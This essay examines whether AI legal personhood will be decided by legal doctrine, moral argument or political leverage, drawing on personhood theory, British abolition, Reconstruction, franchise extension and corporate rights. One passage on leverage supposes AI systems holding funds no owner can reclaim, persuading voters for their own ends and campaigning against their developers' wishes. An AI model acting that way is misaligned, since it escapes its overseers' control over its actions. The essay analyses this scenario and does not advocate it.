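# Whether AI personhood will be decided by legal principle or by political power

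## What legal personhood is and three accounts of who gets it

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights or duties in one's own name. A tenant who signs a lease has this status, and so does the company that owns the building. The tenant's dog lacks it, although the law protects the dog from cruelty. Who counts as a legal person has changed over time. Slave-owning societies classed some human beings as property, and the English doctrine of coverture largely merged a married woman's legal identity into her husband's. Companies gained personhood long ago, and a few countries have recently extended it to rivers and ecosystems. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are the newest candidates. Their prospects depend partly on whether earlier changes came from moral argument, legal reasoning, or the political power of the people who wanted them.

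Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juristic persons, which are non-human entities such as companies and states. For natural persons, Visa Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) points to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to recognition "as a person before the law". On this view, a human being's basic rights belong to them and are not granted for convenience. The law recognises juristic persons because doing so is useful. Simon Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls the first rationale inherent and the second instrumental.

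*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems, between giving them whatever rights seem expedient and giving them the rights their nature supports. Only the second approach depends on moral status, the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. Companies are juristic persons even though few people think they can suffer, and an AI system could become one without anybody believing that it can suffer.

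### Personhood in parts

Owning property, making contracts, suing, speaking and voting are separate powers, and different persons hold different sets of them. An infant can own property and sue through a guardian, but cannot vote and is not liable in court for the harm it causes. As Katherine Forrest explains in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), American companies can own property, make contracts and sue in all fifty states. The Supreme Court has also given them some constitutional rights, including political speech, but they cannot vote.

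*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) builds on this flexibility by treating personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society assembles to suit the entity. A legislature could therefore make an AI agent liable for damage and give it little else. The bundle has to be "addressable", meaning other people can find the entity and hold it to account. Companies meet that condition with a registration, a designated agent and a headquarters, but software has no obvious equivalent. On this account, AI personhood involves several separate questions, such as whether an AI system may own a bank account or vote, and legal principle could decide some of them while political power decides others.

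### The orthodox theory and the bundle theory

Most lawyers would define a person as whatever holds legal rights or duties. Matthew Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces this orthodox theory to the American scholar John Chipman Gray, who set it out in 1909, and to the jurist John Salmond. Both thought that either rights or duties were enough. On this theory, the entity's own characteristics don't matter. The philosopher Richard Tur called personhood an "empty slot" that anything with rights or duties can fill.

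Two theories of what it means to hold a right each cause problems for the orthodox theory of personhood. On the will theory, a right is a legally enforceable choice over somebody else's duty, like a creditor's choice to demand a debt or waive it. Infants can't make such choices, so they have no rights, and the orthodox theory struggles to explain why they are persons. On the interest theory, a being holds a right when somebody's duty serves its interests. Laws against cruelty then give animals rights, which would make them persons, but judges say they are not. Slavery raises the same difficulty. Liebman cites an 1859 case in which Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" whom the state could punish for stealing mail, although the law also counted her as property.

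Another version of the orthodox theory, dominant in civil-law countries, defines a person as anything with the legal capacity to hold rights. Kurki imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She meets this definition, but it would be strange to call her a legal person.

Kurki's alternative is the bundle theory, which treats legal personhood as a cluster of "incidents". The passive incidents are protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, standing (the right to bring a claim before a court), and freedom from being owned. The active incidents are the competence to make contracts or start lawsuits, and liability for one's own wrongs. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. Kurki writes in *Why Things Can Hold Rights* that legal personality is "a matter of degree".

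The theories can differ on whether an AI agent with a bank account is a legal person. Kurki works through several such arrangements in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of the 2019 book *A Theory of Legal Personhood*. In the simplest, an investment bank runs a trading agent. Every trade is in the bank's name and the bank owns the money, so the agent is a tool and not a person under either theory.

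Now suppose the bank sets up a subsidiary with its own account and binds the subsidiary to take whatever legal actions the agent chooses. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law already allows this. The agent can decide whether to sue over a debt or let it go, and the subsidiary's limited liability keeps its duties distinct from the bank's. Kurki concludes that the agent must count as a person under the orthodox theory, but not under the bundle theory, because the bank owns the subsidiary and can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Kurki compares the arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and could take back at will. A defender of the orthodox theory might answer that the rights and duties belong to the subsidiary, which is already a juristic person, and that the agent merely runs it.

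Bayern's last step is to remove the owner. A model statute lets a limited liability company survive for up to ninety days without members, and Bayern argues that the founder can waive that limit and then withdraw. Kurki imagines a property tycoon who endows a company, AI Inc., to promote business in one district and leaves it under an agent's irrevocable control. If a customer owes $5,000 to AI Inc.'s account, the debt could be due only to the agent, so the agent is a legal person even under the bundle theory. Kurki does not vouch for Bayern's reading of company law, and thinks that a legal system that protected such an agent would probably be making a moral error. Still, an agent could become a legal person this way through paperwork alone, without any evidence of moral status.

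### Three accounts and what would count against them

On the moral account, the law grants rights to a being after people see evidence of its moral status, such as an ability to suffer or reason. In Chesterman's version, the law recognises more beings when there is "undeniable moral evidence", which does not yet exist for any AI system. If the account is right, rights should arrive soon after the evidence changes, and beings with a strong claim should get them before beings with a weak one. The account would be weaker if lawmakers accepted the evidence but still refused rights for a long time, or if they granted rights to something with no moral claim while a being with a good one went without. Companies look like an example of the second, since Forrest observes that their legal status in the United States has varied much less than that of women, Black people and Indigenous people. A fair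 reply is that companies hold juristic personhood, which never depended on moral status, but then the moral account explains nothing about an AI system that gets its rights the way a company does.

On the doctrinal account, rights follow from precedent and analogy. Judges ask what the words of a statute cover, how earlier courts read them, and whether the new claimant resembles an old one. If the account is right, a good lawyer should be able to predict the result from statutes and past cases, and the claimant's power should matter little. The account is in trouble if two claimants with equally good analogies get different answers, or if the answer changes with the governing majority while the text stays the same. Uneven use of a rule is also a warning sign. For example, a New York court in 2014 refused personhood to a chimpanzee because chimpanzees cannot bear duties, although infants cannot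 bear them either.

Political leverage is the ability to make refusing a claim damaging for lawmakers, through votes, money, persuasion, allies or the threat of disruption. On the third account, rights go to claimants who have leverage or whose allies have it, and they come when the balance of power shifts, for example in a war or before a close election. The account fails if a group with no votes, money, allies or means of disruption wins rights that go against the interests of powerful people. It also fails if a strong and well-funded campaign keeps losing because the legal text is against it. Almost every group that succeeded had some supporters, so the account can't be disproved if those supporters are counted as leverage after the event. A fair test has to measure leverage before the decision and include the claimants who lost.

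Convenience is harder to place among the three accounts. Joffrey Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that since Roman law, personhood has served practical purposes of governance and has not tracked moral worth. Convenience fits the leverage account when the people who would benefit are pressing for the change, as investors who want limited liability might be. If officials create a new juristic person to solve an administrative problem and nobody has pressed them to, none of the three accounts explains it well.

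Most real cases probably involve a mix of the three. Power may decide the outcome while doctrine supplies the reasons. Moral argument may come first and win allies, who then vote. Or leverage may determine when a reform happens, while doctrine determines what form it takes. Judicial opinions are weak evidence of which factor mattered, because a judge who gives way to pressure will still write an opinion full of precedents. The order of events is better evidence. If a legal argument kept losing for decades and then won soon after its supporters gained power, the argument alone did not decide the matter.

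### How far the law settles the question

Existing law requires little on AI personhood, which supports the leverage account. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could confer personality on AI, that none must, and that all should refrain for now, and describes even human personhood as "a political achievement". Forrest, a former federal judge, calls personhood a "flexible and political concept" and finds nothing that would stop an American court from holding that an AI system qualifies. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws, and courts have long read "person" to include companies. Liebman goes further, arguing that personhood has no stable legal meaning and that disputes about it are therefore political and ethical disputes expressed in legal terms.

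The reply is that text and precedent still bind judges, even if the concept of personhood is loose in theory. Forrest concedes much of this. An AI system without legal status would need somebody else to bring its case, and the word "person" is an obvious obstacle. In *Dobbs* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Supreme Court also signalled that it would read equal protection narrowly. The first American disputes over AI authorship were decided on the wording of statutes and did not settle the legal status of AI.

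In *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), Nadia Banteka collected 53 US cases since 1809 that considered whether an artificial entity was a legal person, and coded the grounds that judges gave. The most common was a basis in statute (47% of cases), followed by the capacity to sue and be sued (40%) and the finding that a statute covered the entity by implication (15%). Banteka concludes that legislators mostly decide who gets personhood, and that the case law does not support personhood for AI.

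The figures show that judges look to statutes first, but they cover only the reasons judges wrote down, which are not always the reasons that moved them. The capacity to sue is also an odd test, because in some of the cases an entity could sue because a statute had already made it a person. Banteka also found 32 different conditions in those 53 cases, which suggests that the doctrine is unsettled.

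Even if the reply is right, legal text constrains only courts and leaves legislatures free. Liebman notes that judges in cases about nonhuman personhood repeatedly tell advocates to take their claims to lawmakers. Idaho and Utah have already passed nonpersonhood statutes, which forbid the state to treat AI systems and other named things as legal persons. Legislators depend on voters and donors more directly than most judges do, so the more tightly the text binds courts, the more the outcome depends on people open to political pressure.

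### Whose leverage, and through what channel

Leverage over elections can come from persuasion, which changes what voters believe or want; from money, which pays for campaigns; from human allies, who organise, lobby and turn out on someone else's behalf; and from voting, for those who have the right to vote. In arguments about AI, who holds the leverage matters just as much as where it comes from, because AI companies, people who sympathise with AI systems, and the systems themselves may have different goals.

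| Channel | AI companies | Sympathetic people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Advertising; choices about how their models discuss politics | Campaigning and public argument | Conversations with voters, in pursuit of the system's own ends |
| Money | Political spending | Donations | Funds that no owner can take back |
| Human allies | Staff, investors, trade groups | Other social movements | Users who take a system's side |
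| Votes | None | Their own | None |

It is easy to mistake a company's power for the power of its products. A company may prefer that its AI systems remain property, which it can sell, copy and switch off. It may also want them to have a limited kind of personhood, to protect itself from liability. Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car that is a legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the harm it does, even though the car owns nothing. If a company won such a law, that would show the company's leverage, not the car's. Baeyaert makes a related point about Europe, where the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025 after companies resisted it. Baeyaert judges that industrial lobbying shapes AI governance as much as legal reasoning does.

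Sympathetic people hold the most familiar kind of leverage, because they can vote, give money and organise for beings that cannot, as campaigners for animals do. If they won personhood for AI systems, that would support the leverage account even if no AI system ever acted for itself.

Leverage held by the systems themselves is the hardest to establish. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind on its developer's instructions exercises the developer's influence. Kurki's test for the bank account also applies here. If an owner can withdraw the money or stop the persuasion at will, the power belongs to the owner. An agent in AI Inc.'s position would be different, and so would a system that kept up a political effort against its developer's wishes.

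Some of the rights that come with personhood would also add to this kind of leverage. A right to own property would let an AI system use money to gain influence, and a right to speak would protect its efforts to persuade people. Forrest warns that an AI system with unlimited free-speech rights could spread misinformation to manipulate people. A legislature that granted one such right for convenience might later find it harder to refuse the others.

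## The end of slavery and the widening of the vote

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The best historical case for the moral account is probably Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807, voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies, and spent decades pressing other countries to stop. Britain had a lot to lose. Its ships carried 52% of the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies, which ran on slave labour, produced 55% of the world's sugar.

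The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, mainly from disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave about 0.23% of national product a year in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. The patrols, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest is business that British merchants gave up and the higher price that British consumers paid for sugar, so the total depends on how much trade Britain would otherwise have done. The separate items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%, so the estimate is rough. Even half that amount would be a lot for a country to give up for people who mostly lived elsewhere and had no vote in Britain.

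It's less clear how much the navy achieved. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that at the peak more than 14% of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, and that the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. It concludes that the patrols reduced the trade only modestly and that Brazil's 1850 ban mattered more. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the trade, but they count Brazil's ban as a result of British coercion.

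Historians have also disagreed about whether Britain acted against its own interests. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited the industrial capitalism that was replacing them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was growing when Parliament acted, and that abolition caused the decline. The trade figures support Drescher. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, and West Indian and other slave-grown sugar was selling in record amounts. Over the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's decline thesis discredited.

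The timing is harder for the moral account to explain. Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. A historian of abolition interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes this as a gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. In Kaufmann and Pape's account, the people who did act were mostly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. They feared that God would punish England for slavery, and they saw the planters as part of the corrupt establishment that kept Dissenters out of universities and public office. Their motives were moral, but they wanted to redeem England as well as free Africans.

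In 1791–92 the abolition movement sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the adult male population. The House of Commons passed an abolition bill in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it, and the French Revolution then made conservatives afraid of any reform. Only about thirty members of the Commons were firmly committed to the cause. Abolition succeeded in 1807 because the aristocratic factions in Parliament wanted to look responsive to the public, and it threatened them less than electoral reform did. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt the activists' cause and get some of its popularity in return.

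Emancipation followed a similar course. The Reform Act of 1832 gave many Dissenters the vote, and they then made up an estimated 21% of the electorate, a share often large enough to decide which party governed. Parliament voted for emancipation the next year. Enslaved people also had some leverage. A large revolt broke out in Jamaica in December 1831, and the abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned the Commons in 1832 that the colonies would face civil war if slavery continued.

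Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the balance of power in domestic politics mattered most. That seems right about the timing of abolition, since moral conviction was about as strong in 1792, when the bill failed, as in 1807, when it passed. But moral conviction explains why so many people wanted abolition at their own expense, and the campaign probably would not have happened without it.

### Reconstruction and its reversal

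The United States ended slavery through war. Four years before the war began, the Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Black Americans, whether free or enslaved, could not be citizens and so could not sue in federal court. That precedent was a poor guide to what followed. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, roughly a tenth of its men. The army needed them, and their service made it harder to argue that they had no claim on the country.

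Louisiana recorded voters by race, which makes it a good place to follow what happened next. Its constitution of 1864 abolished slavery and allowed the legislature to extend the vote to men who qualified through military service, taxes or "intellectual fitness". *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (Medina, 2015) recounts that the legislature gave the vote to no Black men, although free Black residents of New Orleans had been asking for it since 1862. When supporters of Black suffrage tried to hold a convention in the city in July 1866, a white mob massacred them.

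Congress then imposed the change in 1867 by dividing the former Confederate states into military districts and making their full return to the Union conditional on ratifying the Fourteenth Amendment. The three Reconstruction amendments abolished slavery (1865), made people born in the country citizens and guaranteed them equal protection of the laws (1868), and forbade states to deny the vote because of race (1870). In Louisiana, officials registered men of all races under army rule, and 82,907 of the 127,639 registered voters were Black.

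These gains depended on federal enforcement, which weakened quickly. Federal prosecutors won three convictions after white attackers killed Black citizens in the Colfax massacre of 1873. The Supreme Court set the convictions aside in *United States v. Cruikshank*, partly because the indictments had not specified race as the motive for interfering with the vote. The federal government abandoned Reconstruction in 1877. Black registration in Louisiana stayed high for another two decades, although violence and ballot fraud kept many votes from counting, and then collapsed.

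| Date | Black registered voters | White registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 128,150 | 125,407 |
| 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

About 94% of the fall from 130,344 to 5,320 came before the constitutional convention met in February 1898, under registration laws that the legislature had passed in the previous two years. Comparing those two figures, as people often do, therefore overstates the effect of the 1898 constitution. Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025) find that disfranchisement across the South happened in two stages. In Louisiana, fraud and intimidation gave the Democrats control of the state, which they then used to change the law. The figures for 1888 come from Medina, the later ones from 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*, and the January date from *The Louisiana Story*.

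The constitution prolonged the exclusion of Black voters but let many white men register again. It required voters to pay a poll tax and either pass a literacy test or own $300 of taxable property. The "grandfather clause" exempted men from the literacy and property rules if they, their fathers or their grandfathers had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, before Black men in Louisiana could vote. White registration recovered by about 51,000 in two years, while Black registration kept falling, to 598 in 1922.

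The wording never mentioned race, because the Fifteenth Amendment forbade that, but the delegates were open about the purpose. Thomas Semmes, who chaired the convention's judiciary committee, said they had met "to establish the supremacy of the white race". David Ryanes, a former slave who had been a registered voter for thirty years, sued in 1902. The judge had been a delegate to the convention, and one of the opposing lawyers had chaired it. Ryanes's lawyer offered the convention's journal as proof of its intent. The judge refused to consider it, saying the wording was clear, and ruled that an earlier suit barred the case. Louisiana's supreme court then decided that it had no jurisdiction.

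The US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma grandfather clause in 1915, and Louisiana replaced its own in 1921 with a test that let officials reject anyone whose interpretation of the constitution they disliked. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in parishes that used such a test, and that the test had little effect on white registration. The Court struck down the test in 1965. Its opinion (Justia) describes less-educated registrars failing Black applicants who had advanced education.

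Neither the moral nor the doctrinal account easily explains the reversal. Black Louisianans had the same moral claim in 1900 as in 1868, and the Fifteenth Amendment had not changed, but nobody with power over the state was still willing to enforce it. Black people were about 51% of the state's population in the 1890s, so numbers alone did not give them leverage.

The loss was also uneven, because Ryanes was still a legal person who could own property and sue. But disfranchised citizens had lost the vote, which helped protect their other rights, and because Louisiana chose jurors from registered voters, they could no longer serve on juries either. The right to own property or sue is worth less to a group that has no influence over the people who write the laws and judge the cases.

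The amendment did eventually help. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down Louisiana's test, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act the same year. A right that nobody enforces can still help later allies, who don't have to win it again. But these gains are not secure. News From The States (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has struck down part of the Act, and that Louisiana's governor postponed US House primaries to give legislators time to eliminate a Black-majority district.

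### Why an elite might give away the vote

If people in power can take the vote back when nobody stops them, it is odd that they ever extend it to others. In nineteenth-century Britain, a Parliament of landowners repeatedly widened the franchise, or right to vote, although poorer voters were likely to want higher taxes on the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) attributes such reforms to the threat of revolution.

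In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. In most periods the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally, perhaps during a war or a slump, a revolt becomes possible. The elite can then try to prevent it by taxing itself and giving the money to the poor, or by extending the vote. The poor consider the offer and decide whether to revolt.

Giving the poor money costs the elite less than giving them the vote, but the poor have reason to distrust a promise of future payments. Once the danger of revolt passes, the elite still sets the taxes and has no reason to keep paying. The poor know this in advance, so they value the promise only at what they will get now plus what they can expect when a revolt next becomes possible. Extending the vote changes who sets the taxes. The poor then make up a majority of voters and can keep the transfers going even when revolt is not a threat.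 Economists call this a commitment device, because the elite makes its promise believable by giving up the power to break it.

In the model, let y be a poor person's own income in each period, T the largest transfer that taxes can fund, q the chance that a revolt is possible in any future period, and β the weight people put on the next period relative to this one. The vote is worth (y + T)/(1 − β) to a poor person, since the transfer is paid every period. Transfers without the vote are worth β(1 − q)T/(1 − β) less, because none are paid in future periods when a revolt is impossible. The elite extends the vote when a revolt is worth more to the poor than transfers without the vote, but less than the vote.

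An invented example with no discounting shows the same thing. Suppose a revolt is worth 10 to the poor. The elite offers a transfer of 4 now, and there is a one-in-four chance that it will have to pay another 4 in each of four later periods. Each later period is worth 1 on average, so the offer is worth 4 + 4 = 8, and the poor would do better to revolt. The vote gets them only 2.5 per period, but in all five periods, so it is worth 12.5 and they accept it. The elite would rather pay 8, but it extends the vote because the smaller offer would not prevent a revolt.

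Surprisingly, a more frequent threat of revolt makes the elite less likely to extend the vote in this model. If the chance of a renewed threat rises from one in four to one in two, the transfers are worth 4 + 8 = 12. That is worth more than a revolt, so the elite can keep power and pay the transfers. The tipping point is three in eight. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before real democracy, while Britain and France widened the franchise. A well-organised labour movement could expect to keep winning concessions without controlling the government.

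The model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes difficult once they can vote and have formed parties. Louisiana's Democrats took the vote away from Black men about thirty years after Black men got it. If the poor in the example expected to lose the vote after two periods, it would be worth only 5, less than the transfers they had just rejected. So the vote works as a commitment only if someone can enforce it. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the American evidence as more mixed than the European.

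### How well the threat of revolution explains reform

Introducing the reform bill in 1831, the British prime minister, Earl Grey, said its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. But politicians have reasons to exaggerate a danger when they want a bill to pass, so statistical tests are more useful than speeches.

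In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) measured the threat of revolution without relying on what politicians said. They used revolutionary events in other countries, on the theory that news from abroad encourages rebels at home and frightens their rulers. In European data from 1820 to 1938, one additional event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to be at least 2.5 times as important as the measured ones to account for the whole result. But news of a revolution also spreads ideas about equality, so some of the effect could come from persuasion rather than fear, although Aidt and Jensen try to control for the spread of Enlightenment ideas.

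Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, studied the 1832 Act more closely. Farm labourers staged 2,818 "Swing riots" in 1830 and 1831. Most took place between two general elections, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results of the two elections. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung towards the pro-reform Whigs and Radicals. By the simplest estimate, the riots accounted for about half of the parties' gains.

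A second method gives effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole change. It predicts the number of riots in each constituency using its travel time from Sevenoaks, near where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-examined the data and concluded that the gap between the two sets of estimates is an artefact. Aidt and Franck had ignored that riots affected some places more than others and that each additional riot did not have the same effect. The smaller estimate is therefore safer to use.

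Even if the riots did frighten voters, the model fits 1832 only loosely, because the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Act gave it to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year and to better-off tenants in the counties. The elite conceded the vote to the middle class, which might otherwise have joined an uprising, and repressed the labourers. Threats can evidently win rights for people other than those who make them. Peaceful pressure counted too. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck's analysis of the vote on the Act, found that reform had some popular support.

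In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that an elite may extend the vote even without a threat of revolution, because its members have different interests. When few people can vote, politicians win elections by giving favours to small groups of voters, and most of the elite pays for favours that go to somebody else. With a large electorate, such favours become too expensive, so politicians compete by offering things that benefit everybody, such as sewers and clean water, which Britain's growing industrial towns badly needed. A majority of existing voters may therefore want to extend the franchise for their own benefit. On this view, outsiders get rights because insiders disagree about how to govern, and the threat outsiders pose matters less.

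Party competition is another possible explanation. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli carried the 1867 Act after helping to defeat a milder Liberal bill, perhaps hoping that new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, since the electorate grew much faster in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and the party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to control its details. But parties can miscalculate, so the loss is not strong evidence about what the Conservatives had hoped for.

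Women's suffrage is the hardest case for the threat theory, as Acemoglu and Robinson admit. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but nobody expected them to overthrow the state. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the reforms of 1918 and 1928 mostly to changing social values, which would support the moral account. They argue that values had more influence in this case because votes for women did not threaten to redistribute much from rich to poor.

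Dawn Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018) gives politics a larger role. Teele argues that politicians extended the vote to women when they faced close competition and believed they could win women's support, and that suffragists improved their chances by building broad movements and choosing allies carefully. In Britain, the main moderate suffrage organisation allied with the Labour Party in 1912, after years of disappointment with the Liberals. In France, centre-left senators blocked women's suffrage between the wars because they feared women would vote as the Catholic Church wished. French women first voted in 1945, nearly three decades after British women. Values alone do not easily explain this gap, since campaigners in both countries made much the same moral arguments.

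### The objection to the comparison with AI systems

Many people object to comparing AI systems with enslaved people or women without the vote. Enslaved people were human beings who suffered, had families and argued for their own freedom, and the law was wrong about them from the start. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI system, which a company designs, copies and trains on human writing, including writing about suffering. Slaveholders justified slavery by ranking Black people with livestock and tools, so comparing Black people's history with that of a software product can repeat the insult. People who make the comparison may also be claiming the moral authority of abolition for a cause that has not earned it.

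These are good reasons to reject the common argument that because societies were wrong to deny rights to enslaved people, they are probably wrong to deny them to AI systems. Whether an AI system has moral status depends on facts about the system, and the history of slavery contains no evidence about those facts.

The history does contain evidence about how legislatures, courts and parties behave. Parliament failed for decades to act on a widely shared moral belief, and Louisiana's courts declined to enforce a right whose holders had lost their protectors. These institutions failed human beings whose claims were as strong as anyone's, and they may well do the same to AIs, whose moral status is in doubt. They might also make the opposite mistake and grant rights to AIs with no moral status because doing so helps a powerful group.

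The bargaining model applies less easily to AI, although some proposals for AI rights rely on similar reasoning. It requires a claimant that wants something and can credibly threaten to take it, and an elite that would lose a lot by repressing the claimant. Aidt and Jensen's version gives the elite a third option, repression, which it chooses when it would lose less that way than under democracy. Suppressing millions of people is difficult and dangerous, but a company that can switch off a troublesome AI system with little loss would have no reason to bargain with it. That would change only if the company or the public came to depend on the system, or could no longer switch it off. Teele's account requires much less of AI systems, because a party in a close election could promise them rights to attract human voters who care about them.

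## How corporations gained constitutional rights

American corporations cannot vote, and hardly anyone thinks they can suffer, yet they now hold most of the constitutional rights that individuals hold, including free speech and equal protection of the laws. Adam Winkler's *We the Corporations* (2018) traces these gains to two centuries of lawsuits. Unlike abolitionists and suffragists, corporations never marched for their rights or tried to win over the public. They won their first constitutional case in the Supreme Court in 1809, 48 years before the Court ruled against Dred Scott.

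### Rights borrowed from people

The Bank of the United States, which won its case in 1809, was a private bank chartered by Congress. Georgia's lawmakers resented its power and taxed its Savannah branch. The bank refused to pay, and in 1807 a tax collector named Peter Deveaux forced his way in and took two boxes of silver coins. The bank expected to lose in Georgia's courts, so it sued in federal court. But the Constitution allowed federal courts to hear only certain disputes, such as those "between Citizens of different States", and it was unclear whether a bank could be a citizen.

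In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux*, the Supreme Court let the bank claim its members' right to sue. Under this associational argument for corporate rights, people keep their rights when they act together through a company, so the company may assert those rights for them.

The argument does not depend on corporate personhood and often conflicts with it. If a corporation is a separate legal person, it does not automatically have its members' rights. Winkler finds that for most of American history, those who insisted that corporations were persons were usually opponents of corporations who wanted to limit corporate rights.

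Ten years later the Court protected a corporation from its own state legislature. Dartmouth College had a royal charter from 1769 that put twelve trustees in charge and let them choose their successors. In 1816 New Hampshire turned the college into a university and raised the number of trustees to twenty-one, with the governor and his council appointing the new ones. It also gave a new board of overseers a veto over important decisions. The dispute arose from party politics between the Federalist trustees and the Jeffersonian state government, according to teaching material from Oxford University Press. The trustees sued to recover the college's charter, seal and account books. The Court's opinions do not record who paid their lawyers.

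In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the college's charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. It was hard to say whose rights the state had violated, because the donors no longer had any interest in the money, no student had a claim that a court would hear, and the trustees gained nothing for themselves. Marshall answered that the corporation held the donors' rights and "stands in their place".

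Marshall also called a corporation "an artificial being" and wrote that its immortality gave it no "political power, or a political character". He was answering New Hampshire's side, which had argued that the college was a public institution that the legislature could reorganise as it might reorganise a town. Marshall replied that a charter does not make a private body part of the government. The passage therefore helped to protect a corporation from elected lawmakers, although read alone it looks like an assurance that corporations would have no political rights.

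In a separate opinion, Justice Joseph Story wrote that a legislature could keep the power to change a corporation's charter, but only by reserving that power when it granted the charter. Lawmakers therefore had the most control over a corporation before they created it.

### The railroads and the Fourteenth Amendment

The Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection to "any person" gave corporations a much bigger opportunity. In 1882, the Southern Pacific Railroad used it to fight a tax bill in *San Mateo County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*. The railroad's lawyer, Roscoe Conkling, had sat on the congressional committee that drafted the amendment and had recently turned down a seat on the Supreme Court. *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes a justice who considered Conkling the best lawyer to appear before the Court.

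Conkling told the justices that the committee had changed "citizens" to "persons" to cover corporations, and produced an unpublished journal of its meetings as proof. But the committee never made that change, and Winkler's *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement* (2018) reports no evidence that any drafter endorsed the idea.

The *San Mateo* case ended without a ruling, but the railroad had brought other cases to test the same point, and one reached the Court in 1886. *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* concerned whether California could charge the railroad more property tax because of its fences. The justices ruled unanimously for the railroad without deciding the constitutional question. The Court's reporter, whom Quartz describes as a former railroad executive, then added a headnote, a summary printed above the opinion. According to the headnote, the chief justice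 told the lawyers that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether equal protection covered corporations, because "We are all of opinion that it does."

The *Santa Clara* headnote had no legal force, but calling corporate personhood the reporter's invention goes too far. The law professor Pamela Karlan thinks the justices did believe that corporations were persons, and the Court adopted that view in an 1888 opinion, *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*. But the justices in *Santa Clara* gave no reasons and heard no argument on the point, which counts against the doctrinal account.

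Lawyers and lower-court judges did more of the reasoning. *Frankenstein's Baby* (Atkinson, 2022) describes how corporate lawyers and sympathetic federal judges brought cases about Chinese immigrants alongside cases about corporations, and used the combination to extend equal protection from Black Americans to Chinese immigrants, and then to shareholders. Atkinson argues that this litigation also laid the foundation for modern civil rights law.

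At the time, though, the amendment did far more for business. Winkler cites a scholar who set out in 1912 to identify every Fourteenth Amendment case the Supreme Court had heard since 1868, and who found 312 about the rights of corporations and 28 about the rights of Black Americans. Winkler does not name the scholar in the passage, but it was probably Charles Wallace Collins, who published *The Fourteenth amendment and the states* that year. The book's chapter on corporations, *The Corporations and the Twilight Zone*, describes the amendment as a war measure with social and political aims, and Collins did not think it was meant for business.

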